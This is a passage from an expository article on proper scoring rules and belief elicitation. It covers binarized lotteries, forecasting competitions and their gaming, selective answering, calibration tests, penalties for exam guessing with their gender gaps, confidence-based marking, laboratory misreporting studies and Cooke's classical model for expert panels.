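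The same method works with other penalties, such as the absolute error if the questioner wants a median. The penalty generally has to be bounded so that the draw can cover its whole range, which means a logarithmic score has to be capped first.

Kiefer applies a related lottery to quantiles, which are the end points of an interval such as "between 1810 and 1820, with probability 0.9". Suppose a respondent must name the year by which she is 95% sure Tambora had erupted. The questioner then draws a year at random. If the drawn year is later than hers, she wins a prize if Tambora had erupted by then. If it is not later, she gets a ticket with a 95% chance of the same prize. She should prefer the bet on the eruption only when she is more than 95% sure it had happened by the drawn year, and naming her true quantile gives her the bet in exactly those cases.

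These arguments hold only if respondents understand and trust the lottery. That isn't a safe assumption in the laboratory. *Belief Elicitation*, by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, reports error rates above 40% when participants had clear information about the incentives.

Lottery tickets also don't help if the respondent has a stake in the event. Suppose the volcanologist owns a house on the slope, and the prize would be worth twice as much to her after an eruption. If she thinks the probability of an eruption is 0.2, her best report is 0.4/1.2, or about 0.33, because a higher report gives her a better chance of winning if the volcano erupts, when the prize is worth more to her. Hossain and Okui cite a 1995 proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can recover such a person's belief unless the questioner knows her utility function completely. The practical remedy is to ask someone who has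 no stake in the event.

The other repair keeps the ordinary payment and corrects the reports afterwards. *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?* (Sonnemans and Offerman, 2001) presented an early method, which corrected for both risk attitude and the way people distort probabilities when weighing them. *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) extended proper scoring rules to modern theories of choice under risk and ambiguity, and showed in an experiment that the approach was feasible. The questioner first learns what a respondent reports for events with known probabilities, such as draws from an urn, and then uses that relation to infer the beliefs behind her other reports. If she reports 0.74 for an urn in which 80 of the 100 balls are red, her 0.74 for the volcano probably means 0.8.

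This avoids assuming a particular theory of how people handle risk, but it takes a lot of measurement for each respondent. It also can't recover a belief from a report of exactly 0.5 if she gives that report for every belief between 1/3 and 2/3. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker proposed in 2011 to add a constant to one of the two payments. In the example, adding $100 to the payment if the volcano erupts keeps the rule proper, but the only report that pays a sure amount is now 0 instead of 0.5, so respondents no longer have that reason to cluster at 0.5.

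### Contests with one winner

Many forecasters aren't paid according to their scores. They compete for a prize or a place at the top of a ranking, so they care about their chance of beating the others. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has probability 0.8 and another who believes it has probability 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so by her own estimate her chance of winning is 0.2. Reporting 0.95 instead would raise that chance to 0.8, because she would then win if the event happened.

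*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care partly about a proper score and partly about doing better than a rival. Such a forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. Risk aversion has the opposite effect, so a decision-maker can't correct a report without knowing which incentive the forecaster faced.

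When a prize goes to the forecaster with the best score, adding questions reduces how much she should exaggerate to maximize her chance of winning, but some exaggeration still helps. Suppose 100 forecasters all know that ten events are fair coin tosses. If they all report 0.5, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of the prize. If one of them instead reports 0.6 for heads on every toss, she wins if at least six tosses come up heads, which has a probability of 38%. Her expected Brier score worsens only from 0.25 to 0.26. With 1,000 tosses, she would almost certainly lose by reporting 0.6, but she would win about 36% of the time by reporting 0.51.

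Competitors do this in practice. Andrew Landgraf, who built the winning model in a 2017 contest on the website Kaggle to predict college basketball games, told the site that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. Exaggeration doesn't always make the pooled forecast less accurate. Witkowski and colleagues mention a model by Lichtendahl and others in which the simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. They reply that better ways of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averages, and can make use of honest reports.

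A forecasting contest that picks its winner by a deterministic rule cannot make honesty strictly the best choice for every forecaster. Once the others have reported, each report a forecaster could submit determines the set of outcomes in which she wins. There are only finitely many such sets but infinitely many probabilities she might believe, so some different reports must make her win in the same outcomes and therefore give her the same chance of winning.

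Witkowski and colleagues therefore choose the winner by lottery. With n forecasters and a score R between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier penalty, forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − the average R of the other forecasters).

These probabilities add up to 1. Forecaster i can't influence the others' average, so subtracting it doesn't change her best report, and her chance of winning behaves like a proper score. Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* introduced the idea of paying each forecaster relative to the rest. Dividing each score by the total would also make the probabilities add up to 1, but it would break the incentive to report honestly, because the total differs between outcomes.

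In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster gives herself a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports honestly and 49.4% if she reports 0.95. Honest reporting is now better for her, but only by about one percentage point. The lottery also keeps forecasters' attitudes to risk from affecting their reports, because only the chance of winning matters.

The lottery often picks the wrong person. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so in a field of 100 even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues hold one lottery per event and award the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%. Honest reporting remains the best strategy as long as forecasters believe that news about one event wouldn't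 change their beliefs about another.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) improved the guarantee by showing that the number of events needed grows in proportion to the number of forecasters, not its square. That number can still be large. If two forecasters' expected scores differ by 0.02, the better one wins each lottery with probability 0.51 and needs about 6,800 events for a 95% chance of the prize. An organiser with 50 questions has to choose between a ranking that forecasters can game and a lottery that is close to a coin toss. An organiser who has the money and doesn't need a winner can avoid this choice by paying each forecaster her own score.

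### Choosing which questions to answer

A respondent can also improve its score without misstating any probability, by skipping the questions it is least sure of, if the scorer drops skipped questions from the average. Suppose a respondent is 95% sure of its answers to 50 questions and 50% sure of its answers to another 50, and is calibrated on both. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 on each question in the first group and 0.25 on each in the second. If it answers everything, its expected mean penalty is 0.149. If it skips the second group, its expected mean penalty is 0.0475.

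A calibrated rival that is 85% sure of all 100 answers has an expected score of 0.1275. The rival scores better when both answer everything. When the first respondent skips questions, it appears far better than the rival, although nobody has learned anything more from it.

Dropping skipped questions makes a question worth answering only if its expected penalty is below the average of the others. Followed to the end, the policy is to answer the single question one is surest about. The result depends heavily on what the scorer does with the blanks:

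| Treatment of a skipped question | Expected mean if it answers all 100 | Expected mean if it skips the uncertain 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped from the average | 0.149 | 0.0475 |
| Penalty of 0.16 | 0.149 | 0.104 |
| Penalty of 0.25 | 0.149 | 0.149 |

With a penalty of 0.25 for skipping a question, skipping gains nothing, and the two respondents rank as they would if both answered every question. With a penalty of 0.16, the respondent that skips still scores better than the better-informed one. The lower penalty may be right for a questioner who prefers no answer to a coin-flip guess, but the score then measures something other than knowledge.

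Another fix is to use relative scores, as in the contest lottery. The scorer compares each answer with the other respondents' average on the same question, adds up the differences, and gives 0 for a skip. Easy questions then add little to anyone's score, because everyone does well on them. A respondent should answer whenever it expects to beat the average. The scorer must add the differences rather than average them, or respondents will again answer only where their advantage is greatest. The scheme also discourages people who know something, but less than the others, from answering, even though their answers might improve a pooled forecast.

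### Beliefs that don't come down to one number

A forecaster may be able to say only that the chance of rain tomorrow is between 0.5 and 0.7. A respondent with ordinary probabilities can work out a 90% interval for the year of an eruption, but this forecaster is uncertain about the probability itself, and she can't average that uncertainty out. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.8 is clearly a mistake for her, since 0.7 does better whichever probability in her range is right. Within the range, the best report depends on which probability is right, and she has no single belief about that to report honestly.

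A 2012 result by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane limits how well we can score a forecaster who reports a range of probabilities. As Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) summarise it in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, no real-valued score can be strictly proper for such forecasts, and a rule must either give up on rewarding honesty or let some forecasts outscore less precise ones.

Singh and colleagues prove a version of their own, in which the honest range must do at least as well as any other report under every probability it contains. No useful score can meet this requirement. Someone who knows nothing has the range from 0 to 1, so that report must score at least as well as any other under every probability. Because these include 0 and 1, it must do so whether or not it rains. Suppose someone else believes exactly 0.6. Her honest report must do at least as well, at 0.6, as the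 report "between 0 and 1". Since it can't score higher in either outcome, it must score the same in both. The same argument applies to any other belief short of certainty, so a score can meet the requirement only by giving all such beliefs the same points.

Singh and colleagues address this by including the decision-maker who will use the forecast. She has to turn a range into a decision, perhaps by acting on its midpoint or its lower end. If she announces that she will use the midpoint and pays the forecaster a share of what the decision earns, the forecaster can compare reports. However, "0.6", "0.5 to 0.7" and "0.4 to 0.8" then lead to the same decision and the same payment. She therefore announces only a probability distribution over rules and draws the actual rule after she receives the report. That rule might put all the weight on the upper end, or three-quarters of it on the lower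 end.

Suppose the payment depends on the Brier penalty of the number that the drawn rule produces, and the weight w on the upper end is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The forecaster with the range 0.5 to 0.7 compares her report with 0.5 + 0.2w for each possible w, and only her true range produces that number every time. Reporting the single number 0.6 instead adds (0.1 − 0.2w)² to the penalty, or about 0.003 on average.

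The mechanism escapes the impossibility result by assuming that the forecaster judges her own prospects by the decision-maker's rules. When the draw puts weight w on the upper end, she must treat 0.5 + 0.2w as her own probability of rain. A forecaster who prepares for the worst would instead report exactly 0.5, because that report guarantees her an expected penalty of 0.25 anywhere in her range, while any other report has a higher expected penalty if the true probability is 0.5. Her report would then conceal her uncertainty completely. The mechanism works for forecasters who accept someone else's way of settling their indecision, and whether real forecasters would do so is an empirical question.

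### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A questioner might check calibration over a long series of forecasts instead of scoring them. A forecaster who knows the base rate can pass this check by always reporting it. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that even a forecaster who knows nothing can pass in the long run, whatever the outcomes, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

The forecaster has to randomise, because an opponent who can predict each forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keep it dry otherwise, and the forecasts would be badly wrong at every level. If the opponent can't foresee a random draw, the forecaster can defend herself by using only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and tracking whether it has rained too often or too rarely after each. After forecasts of 0 it can only have rained too often, and after forecasts of 1 only too rarely.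 If the rain has matched some value exactly, she uses that value. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring values, say 0.6 and 0.7, with too much rain after the lower and too little after the upper.

She picks 0.6 or 0.7 at random, favouring the one with the smaller error. If it rains, the record at 0.7 improves or the one at 0.6 gets worse. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. With the right odds, these effects nearly cancel on average whether or not it rains, so the opponent can't build up a large error. She can make the remaining error as small as she likes by using a finer scale.

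In 2003, Sandroni showed that the same problem affects any test of a finite series of forecasts that someone who knows the true probabilities would almost always pass. The test can be treated as a game between the forecaster, who tries to pass, and an opponent, who chooses the weather's probabilities to make her fail. If the opponent had to reveal those probabilities first, the forecaster could repeat them and almost always pass. By the minimax theorem, it makes no difference which side has to reveal its randomised strategy first. So there is also a randomised way of forecasting that almost always passes, whatever sequence of weather occurs, and it requires no knowledge of weather.

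Proper scores are still useful, because calibration removes only the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition. If it rains on 30% of days, a calibrated but ignorant forecaster is assured of a long-run Brier score of about 0.21 or better. Anna got 0.21 by always reporting 0.3, while Ben, who could tell doubtful claims from promising ones, got 0.15. A proper score still separates the two if they face the same questions. Even with the trick available, a respondent with a belief about a single question still does best by reporting it.

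The results do mean that a scorer can't certify a forecaster's knowledge from her record alone. Suppose the scorer passes anyone whose average Brier score is close to the average p(1 − p) of her own forecasts. An honest expert would pass this test over a long series, so by Sandroni's argument an ignorant forecaster could too. An absolute pass mark, such as a Brier score of 0.15, would fail even the best possible forecaster if the events were hard to predict. The bookkeeping trick requires an outcome after each forecast, so respondents can't use it when they give all their probabilities before any question resolves.

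### Too little reward for finding out more

The volcanologist may be willing to report her beliefs honestly and still not bother to read the seismograph. Under a proper score, an honest respondent expects a reward of G(p), where G is the convex function from the general construction. Research that moves her from a prior belief to one of several possible later beliefs raises her expected reward by the average of G over those later beliefs, minus G at the prior. Because G is convex, this gain is never negative, but it can be tiny.

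If a forecaster is paid 1 − (r − y)², where r is the probability she reports and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, research raises her expected payment by the variance of the probabilities she might hold afterwards. Suppose reading the seismograph would move her from 0.5 to either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal chances. That adds just 0.01 to an expected payment of 0.75. If she would give up 0.05 of her payment to avoid the trip to the instrument, she will stay at home and honestly report 0.5.

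In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) looked for the proper score that most rewards such effort when payments must stay between 0 and 1. For a single claim, the best G is V-shaped, with its lowest point at the prior belief. With a prior of 0.5, this amounts to a bet. A report above 0.5 pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, a report below 0.5 pays 1 if the claim is false and nothing otherwise, and a report of 0.5 pays one half. Reading the seismograph now raises her expected payment by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6, so she makes the trip.

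In terms of abstention tests, the V-shaped score puts all its weight on a single threshold at the prior, where any piece of news is most likely to change the decision. The Brier score spreads its weight evenly, so most of it falls on thresholds that the seismograph reading would never cross. But a score with a single threshold is proper without being strictly proper, so any report on the correct side of the threshold earns the same expected score, whether or not it is exact. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper score restores strictness with almost no loss of incentive. However, the penalty for an inexact report is then equally small.

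The designer needs to know the prior, though not what the research might show. Li and colleagues prove that if the best possible gain is c, the quadratic rule's gain can be as low as c², as it is in the example, where c is 0.1. If the designer doesn't know the prior, no single rule beats the quadratic one by more than a constant factor in the worst case. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) also finds settings in which the quadratic or the logarithmic rule is best for a designer with limited knowledge of what the respondent could learn. The Brier score is therefore a reasonable default when the designer knows little, but a poor one when she knows the prior and the available evidence is weak.

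When there are several questions, averaging the scores can weaken the incentive to do research. Suppose a respondent faces ten yes-or-no questions with priors of 0.5, and a day in the library has a 10% chance of settling each one. If the questioner averages ten V-shaped scores, the day adds 0.05 to the expected payment. If the respondent can instead choose which one question counts after doing her research, the day adds about 0.33, because she has a 65% chance of settling at least one. Li and colleagues show that this kind of rule is close to optimal in general, and that its advantage over averaging can grow in proportion to the number of questions. Letting respondents pick their questions distorts a ranking of who knows most, but here it makes the research worth doing.

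These results treat effort as a single decision to work or not. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) shows that when the respondent can keep learning and stop at any time, the rule that elicits the most effort is not always V-shaped, so it may have to offer more than a bet on whether the claim will turn out to be true.

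## Experiments with people in exams and laboratories

Exam boards have long deducted marks for wrong answers, which is called formula scoring. A blind guess on a question with k options is right with probability 1/k, and a penalty of 1/(k − 1) of a mark makes its expected mark zero. With five options, the penalty is a quarter of a mark, and a blind guess earns 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0 on average. The SAT, a test that American colleges use for admissions, followed this rule until 2016.

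A penalty of 1/4 of a mark for a wrong answer puts the confidence threshold at 0.2, the chance of guessing right among five options. A candidate therefore never raises her expected mark by leaving a blank. If she can rule out one option, guessing among the rest adds 1/16 of a mark on average, and if she can rule out three, it adds 3/8.

If every candidate answers every question, deducting a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer doesn't change their order. Someone with R right answers out of N gets R − (N − R)/4 = 1.25R − 0.25N, which ranks people exactly as R does. The penalty can change the ranking only when candidates leave questions blank. Leaving a question blank instead of guessing blindly makes a candidate's mark depend less on luck, but if she half knew the answer, the mark also reflects less of her knowledge.

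### Who leaves questions blank

Katherine Baldiga ran an experiment on which questions people skip, described in her working paper *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2012) and published in 2014. She recruited 406 people, about two-thirds of them students, to a laboratory at Harvard Business School. They could answer or skip each of 20 history questions from SAT practice papers. Baldiga had removed one wrong option from each question, so even a blind guess earned 1/16 of a mark on average under the quarter-mark penalty for wrong answers. A comparison group of 102 people faced no penalty.

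The participants then accepted or declined 20 gambles with the same stakes as the questions. Finally, they answered the 20 questions again, without the option to skip, and reported how likely they thought each answer was to be right. This round measured their knowledge separately from their willingness to guess.

Without a penalty, all but one person answered every question. With the penalty, men left an average of 1.57 questions blank and women 2.84. When participants had to answer the questions they had skipped, they got 39% right, which would have earned them about 0.24 marks per question. They had skipped these questions even though they overestimated their chances of getting them right. Their average estimate was between 54% and 62%, depending on the group, well over the 20% needed to make answering worthwhile.

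Women scored 0.47 marks lower on the 20-mark test than men who had the same number of right answers in the final round. That is about a tenth of a standard deviation, but it moved a woman down nearly five places in a ranking of about 150. Baldiga (2014) found no difference between men's and women's confidence in their answers, but women accepted fewer risky gambles. After she controlled for whether people knew the answer, women were 6.0 percentage points more likely than men to skip a question. The gap fell to 3.9 points when she also controlled for stated confidence and the riskiest gamble accepted. She concludes that differences in risk preferences explain less than half of the gap.

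Her estimate may understate the role of risk. Nearly a quarter of the people who faced the penalty chose inconsistently among the gambles, for example by accepting one and declining a safer one, so the measure of risk attitude is noisy and will explain less of the gap than the attitude itself does. *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness and Literacy* (2021) argues that women respond to such choices as any risk-averse person should, and that a "do not know" in a financial quiz is no evidence that they are afraid to answer.

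But people's attitudes to risk may vary with the setting. About 65% of the men and 80% of the women declined a gamble with a 30% chance of winning, although it was worth 0.125 marks on average. Yet both groups skipped fewer than half of the history questions when they were about 30% sure of the answer. Presenting the quiz as an SAT also reduced the average number of blanks from 2.9 to 1.6, but didn't significantly change the gap between men and women. Baldiga suggests that the label may have reminded people of the standard advice to guess after eliminating an option.

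### Evidence from real examinations

Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, used about 10,000 mathematics tests to study the effect of rewarding blanks. Wrong answers always scored 0, while blanks scored 0 on half of the questions and 1 on the other half. Women left significantly more blanks than men when blanks earned a mark. The difference was larger among able and older participants, and Iriberri and Rey-Biel report that it lowered women's final scores. So giving credit for blanks, instead of deducting marks for mistakes, doesn't remove the gender difference.

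Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022), in *Hit or Miss?*, studied a test with much higher stakes, the Turkish university entrance exam. They used candidates' total scores because they had no record of individual answers. Their method works because the penalty for wrong answers makes some totals much more common than others. For example, on a 40-question test with a quarter-mark penalty, someone who answers everything can score 40, 38.75, 37.5 and so on, but never 39. If many candidates have these scores, many probably answered everything. With a model of how candidates decide whether to answer, researchers can then estimate candidates' attitudes to risk from the pattern of totals.

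Women and high-ability candidates were significantly more risk-averse, but the effect on scores was small. *Hit or miss?* concludes that a higher penalty would make the exam more precise with minimal impact on gender bias. Baldiga's gap of a tenth of a standard deviation is also small by most standards and matters mainly to people close to a cut-off, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The Turkish estimates depend on an assumed model of candidates' choices, whereas Baldiga directly observed which questions people skipped and whether they knew the answers.

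A higher penalty also means that boldness can lower a candidate's expected score, whereas under the quarter-mark penalty only caution can. If the penalty is a full mark, the threshold for answering rises to 0.5, and a candidate who answers with a 0.3 chance of being right expects to lose 0.4 marks each time. More candidates then have good reason to leave a blank where they would only be guessing, so their marks depend less on luck. Marks still partly reflect attitude to risk at any penalty, because two people with the same knowledge can make different choices near the threshold.

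Dropping the penalty for wrong answers, as the SAT did, removes cautious candidates' reason to leave blanks, but it makes marks depend more on luck. Candidates who guess blindly on 20 five-option questions get four right on average, but about one in five will get six or more, and about one in five will get two or fewer. Some candidates also leave blanks when there is no penalty. Baldiga cites a study of high-school students in Jerusalem by Ben-Shakhar and Sinai, in which girls skipped more questions than boys even without a penalty and with explicit instructions to guess.

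### Marking answers by confidence

A candidate who leaves a question blank under formula scoring earns nothing for partial knowledge. Confidence-based marking lets her answer cautiously and still earn marks. The physiologist A. R. Gardner-Medwin devised the scheme. According to *Confidence Based Marking*, University College London introduced it in 1994 to improve students' study habits. Students answer each question and choose a confidence level of 1, 2 or 3. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks respectively, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6.

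If a student's answer has probability p of being right, her expected mark is p at level 1, 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 at level 2, and 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6 at level 3. Level 2 beats level 1 when 4p − 2 > p, which means p > 2/3. Level 3 beats level 2 when 9p − 6 > 4p − 2, which means p > 4/5.

| Probability of being right | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
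| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.4 | 1.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.8 | 2.55 |

Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* describes giving students these switching points as percentages (67% and 80%) and as odds (2:1 and 4:1). The teaching software Moodle has adopted the scheme, and its *Using certainty-based marking* explains that the levels are numbers because phrases such as "very sure" mean different things to different people.

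The scheme is equivalent to three abstention tests added together. An answer at level 1 gains one mark if right and loses nothing if wrong. Moving up to level 2 gains one more mark if the answer is right but loses two if it is wrong, so the threshold is a 2/3 probability of being right. Moving up to level 3 gains another mark if right but loses a further four if wrong, so the threshold is 4/5. Because the scheme has so few thresholds, it is proper but not strictly proper.

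Attitude to risk still affects the marks, but less. A cautious student who is 85% sure and picks level 2 gives up 0.25 marks on average, compared with 1.65 if she left the question blank.

Gardner-Medwin (2006) reports in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* that the college had by then used the scheme in 17 exams for first- and second-year medical students. Each exam had 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 candidates. Students who misjudge their certainty under this scheme seem mostly to be too cautious. In one exam, 41 students (14%) were significantly underconfident, and only two were significantly overconfident. In one typical underconfident pattern, a student got 83% of her answers right at level 1, 89% at level 2 and 99% at level 3. She would have scored more by choosing level 3 for nearly every answer. Her level 1 answers would then have averaged 1.47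 marks instead of 0.83.

An examiner can correct for poor calibration with the same kind of recalibration that turned Carla's reports into Ben's. The examiner takes all the answers a student gave at one confidence level and re-marks them at whichever level would have given her the highest total. In practice, this raised marks by only 1.5% on average, so poor calibration had lost most students few marks. If students knew about the correction in advance, they would still have reason to separate their reliable answers from their doubtful ones, but much less reason to choose the right level for each group.

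*Confidence-Based Marking*, an account of the college's programme to spread the scheme, cites Gardner-Medwin and Gahan (2003) for the claim that the scheme's marks are more reliable and valid than the number of right answers. Reliability here means consistency, for example between a student's marks on two halves of an exam. Higher reliability could partly come from temperament. A student who habitually picks level 1 will do so in both halves, which makes her two marks agree without measuring her knowledge of physiology any better. A better check is whether confidence-based marks on one half predict the number of right answers on the other half better than the number right on the first half does.

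The marks also look low. A student who gets 80% of her answers right and always chooses level 2 averages 1.2 marks out of 3, or 40%. Gardner-Medwin acknowledges in *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* that this causes problems with how students see their results. Still, *Confidence Based Marking* describes students as readily embracing the scheme and calls it puzzling that so few teachers use it.

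### Repeating a known probability

When a student chooses level 1 and gets the answer right, an examiner can't tell whether she doubted the answer or was playing safe, because only she knows how likely she thought it was to be right. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, avoided this problem by telling people the probability and asking them to report it back.

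The participants were undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, about 60 in each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the screen displayed the chance that it had picked the red one, such as 8 in 10. Participants first reported how likely the red urn was, then revised their reports after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn. The researchers paid them in lottery tickets for an $8 prize, using the binarized scoring rule.

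Everyone learned that an accurate report would give the best chance of winning, but how much else they learned about the lottery varied. Danz and colleagues counted any first report that differed from the stated probability as false.

| What participants learned about the lottery | False reports, all probabilities | False reports when the probability wasn't 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full numerical odds | 41.5% | 52.8% |
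| Full odds and a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description of the rule in words | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Nothing further | 21.7% | 20.3% |

When the true probability was 0.5, the odds had almost no effect, and about a quarter of reports were false with or without them. At 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, the odds more than doubled false reports. With full odds, 54% of the false reports at these probabilities lay between the true number and 0.5, and 33% erred towards the nearer extreme. Without the odds, false reports no longer tended towards the centre.

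A participant who knows the chance of red is 0.8 may be tempted to report 0.7 instead. Her chance of winning then falls from 96% to 91% if the urn is red and rises from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Her overall chance falls by only one percentage point, but the change looks attractive to anyone who compares the 15-point gain with the 5-point loss without weighting them by how likely each colour is. Several participants wrote that they had stayed near 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize.

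Risk aversion doesn't explain this behaviour, because the binarized rule should neutralise its effect and participants' choices in separate gambles didn't predict who misreported. Participants misreported partly because they had difficulty combining the two lotteries, since false reports fell when the calculator did this for them. Danz and colleagues attribute roughly 25% of the false reports at the uneven probabilities to this difficulty, 38% to the task itself and 37% to other features of the incentives, such as the appeal of hedging.

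Another group was not told the odds at first but saw what chance of winning their reports had earned after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues also asked 162 people to choose among eleven pairs of lotteries with the same odds as the reporting task, without mentioning beliefs. Most failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance. When the chance of red was 0.2, half of them chose a pair closer to the centre.

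These distortions can change the conclusions of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund on why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants were not given the odds, men rated their chance of winning 15 percentage points higher than equally able women did, which helped to explain why more men entered. The gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant when participants were given the odds. A researcher using the second set of reports would have concluded that confidence played no part.

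### Asking without explaining the payment

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original laboratory data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but it doesn't show that other participants would have the same bias. Danz and colleagues did find a similar effect in an online experiment with ordinary payment by the Brier score, where displaying the odds raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%.

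*The Binarized Scoring Rule*, the published version of Hossain and Okui's paper, reported the binarized rule's first test, in which the rule brought predictions closer to the true probabilities than the quadratic rule did. Both results can hold, because one rule can beat another and still work worse when respondents see its odds than when they don't.

A questioner could therefore truthfully tell people that accuracy gives them the best chance of the prize, and leave out the details. Only one of the 60 participants who received no further information asked to see the payment rule. Danz and colleagues found this version more accurate but were uneasy about it because it relies on people trusting an assurance they can't check. It may also stop working if respondents return often enough to learn the odds from their payments, as the group with feedback did.

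Some researchers have gone further and removed the payment for accuracy. In an online experiment, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared two incentive schemes with plain unpaid questions. One scheme was the binarized rule. In the other, respondents stated, in effect, how good a lottery would have to be before they preferred it to a bet on the event. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their study, says that the theoretical benefits of such schemes don't always produce better data. Danz and colleagues, however, cite earlier experiments in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones. There is a stronger case for leaving out the details of the payment than for removing the payment itself.

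Danz and colleagues also suggest asking for less detail. If a researcher only needs to know whether someone's belief exceeds 30%, she can ask just that and set the rewards so that answering truthfully has a large, obvious advantage. This is a single abstention test. It doesn't reveal the exact probability, but people can understand the incentive. Confidence-based marking makes a similar compromise by using only three confidence levels.

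### From students to experts

Experimenters can hold a belief fixed and change only the payment, which let the Pittsburgh experiment identify a distortion that would have been invisible among real forecasters. But the stakes in a laboratory are artificial. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 cost a participant one percentage point of an $8 prize, or 8 cents. In Baldiga's experiment, where a mark was worth 50 cents and only one of three parts counted for payment, skipping a question cost about 4 cents on average. People may not think carefully about such small sums.

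Higher stakes would give people more reason to work out the best policy, but would also give cautious people more to lose. The Turkish candidates still differed in their attitudes to risk when university places depended on their scores. Experts also face consequences that laboratory scores and payments leave out. A volcanologist may lose the public's trust if she gives a probability of 0.9 to an eruption that never comes, or her place on the next panel if she says "I don't know". An experiment with students can't show how she will weigh these losses against a payment for accuracy.

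No one gives an expert the correct probability to report. When the Pittsburgh participants had to work out a probability from the balls they had seen, they almost never got the exact answer unless the draw had made it certain. With full odds on the screen, 33% of their reports were more than 15 percentage points from the correct value, compared with 25% to 28% in most of the other versions. The payment rule still made a difference, but it did not cause most of the large errors.

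## Track records of expert panels and forecasting tournaments

Analysts cannot look up the probability an expert should have given, but they can test her with questions about quantities whose true values are already on record. The mathematician Roger Cooke used this idea in the classical model, his method for combining expert judgements. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory has long used it to assess volcanic hazards, and the World Health Organization used it to estimate how much of the burden of certain diseases comes from food.

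### Cooke's classical model

The analyst asks a panel of experts the questions she needs answered, along with seed questions from the same field. She knows the answers to the seed questions, or will know them before the study ends. For every question, each expert gives three quantiles: the values that the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

These numbers divide the possible values into four ranges. If an expert is calibrated, the true values fall into the ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With N seed questions, the analyst compares the observed share sᵢ in each range with the expected share pᵢ by computing

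2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

This statistic is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match worsens. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by chance, taken from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is a p-value, so higher is better, whereas a lower expected calibration error is better.

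An expert's information score is higher when her intervals are narrower. For each question, the analyst sets a background range wide enough to include all the experts' quantiles. She spreads the expert's probability evenly within each of the four ranges and computes Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the expert gives to range i and rᵢ is the fraction of the background range that range i takes up. The information score is the average of this sum over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score if her calibration score reaches a cut-off, and is zero otherwise. The panel's answer to each target question is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

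Suppose three experts, Dora, Emil and Farid, answer ten seed questions. They all give the same medians, always in the middle of the background range, but their 90% intervals differ in width, covering 60% of that range for Dora, 30% for Emil and 10% for Farid. The table shows how many true values fell into each expert's four ranges. The cut-off is 0.05.

| Expert | Below 5% quantile | 5% quantile to median | Median to 95% quantile | Above 95% quantile | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
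| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dora | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.155 | 38% |
| Emil | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.249 | 62% |
| Farid | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0 |

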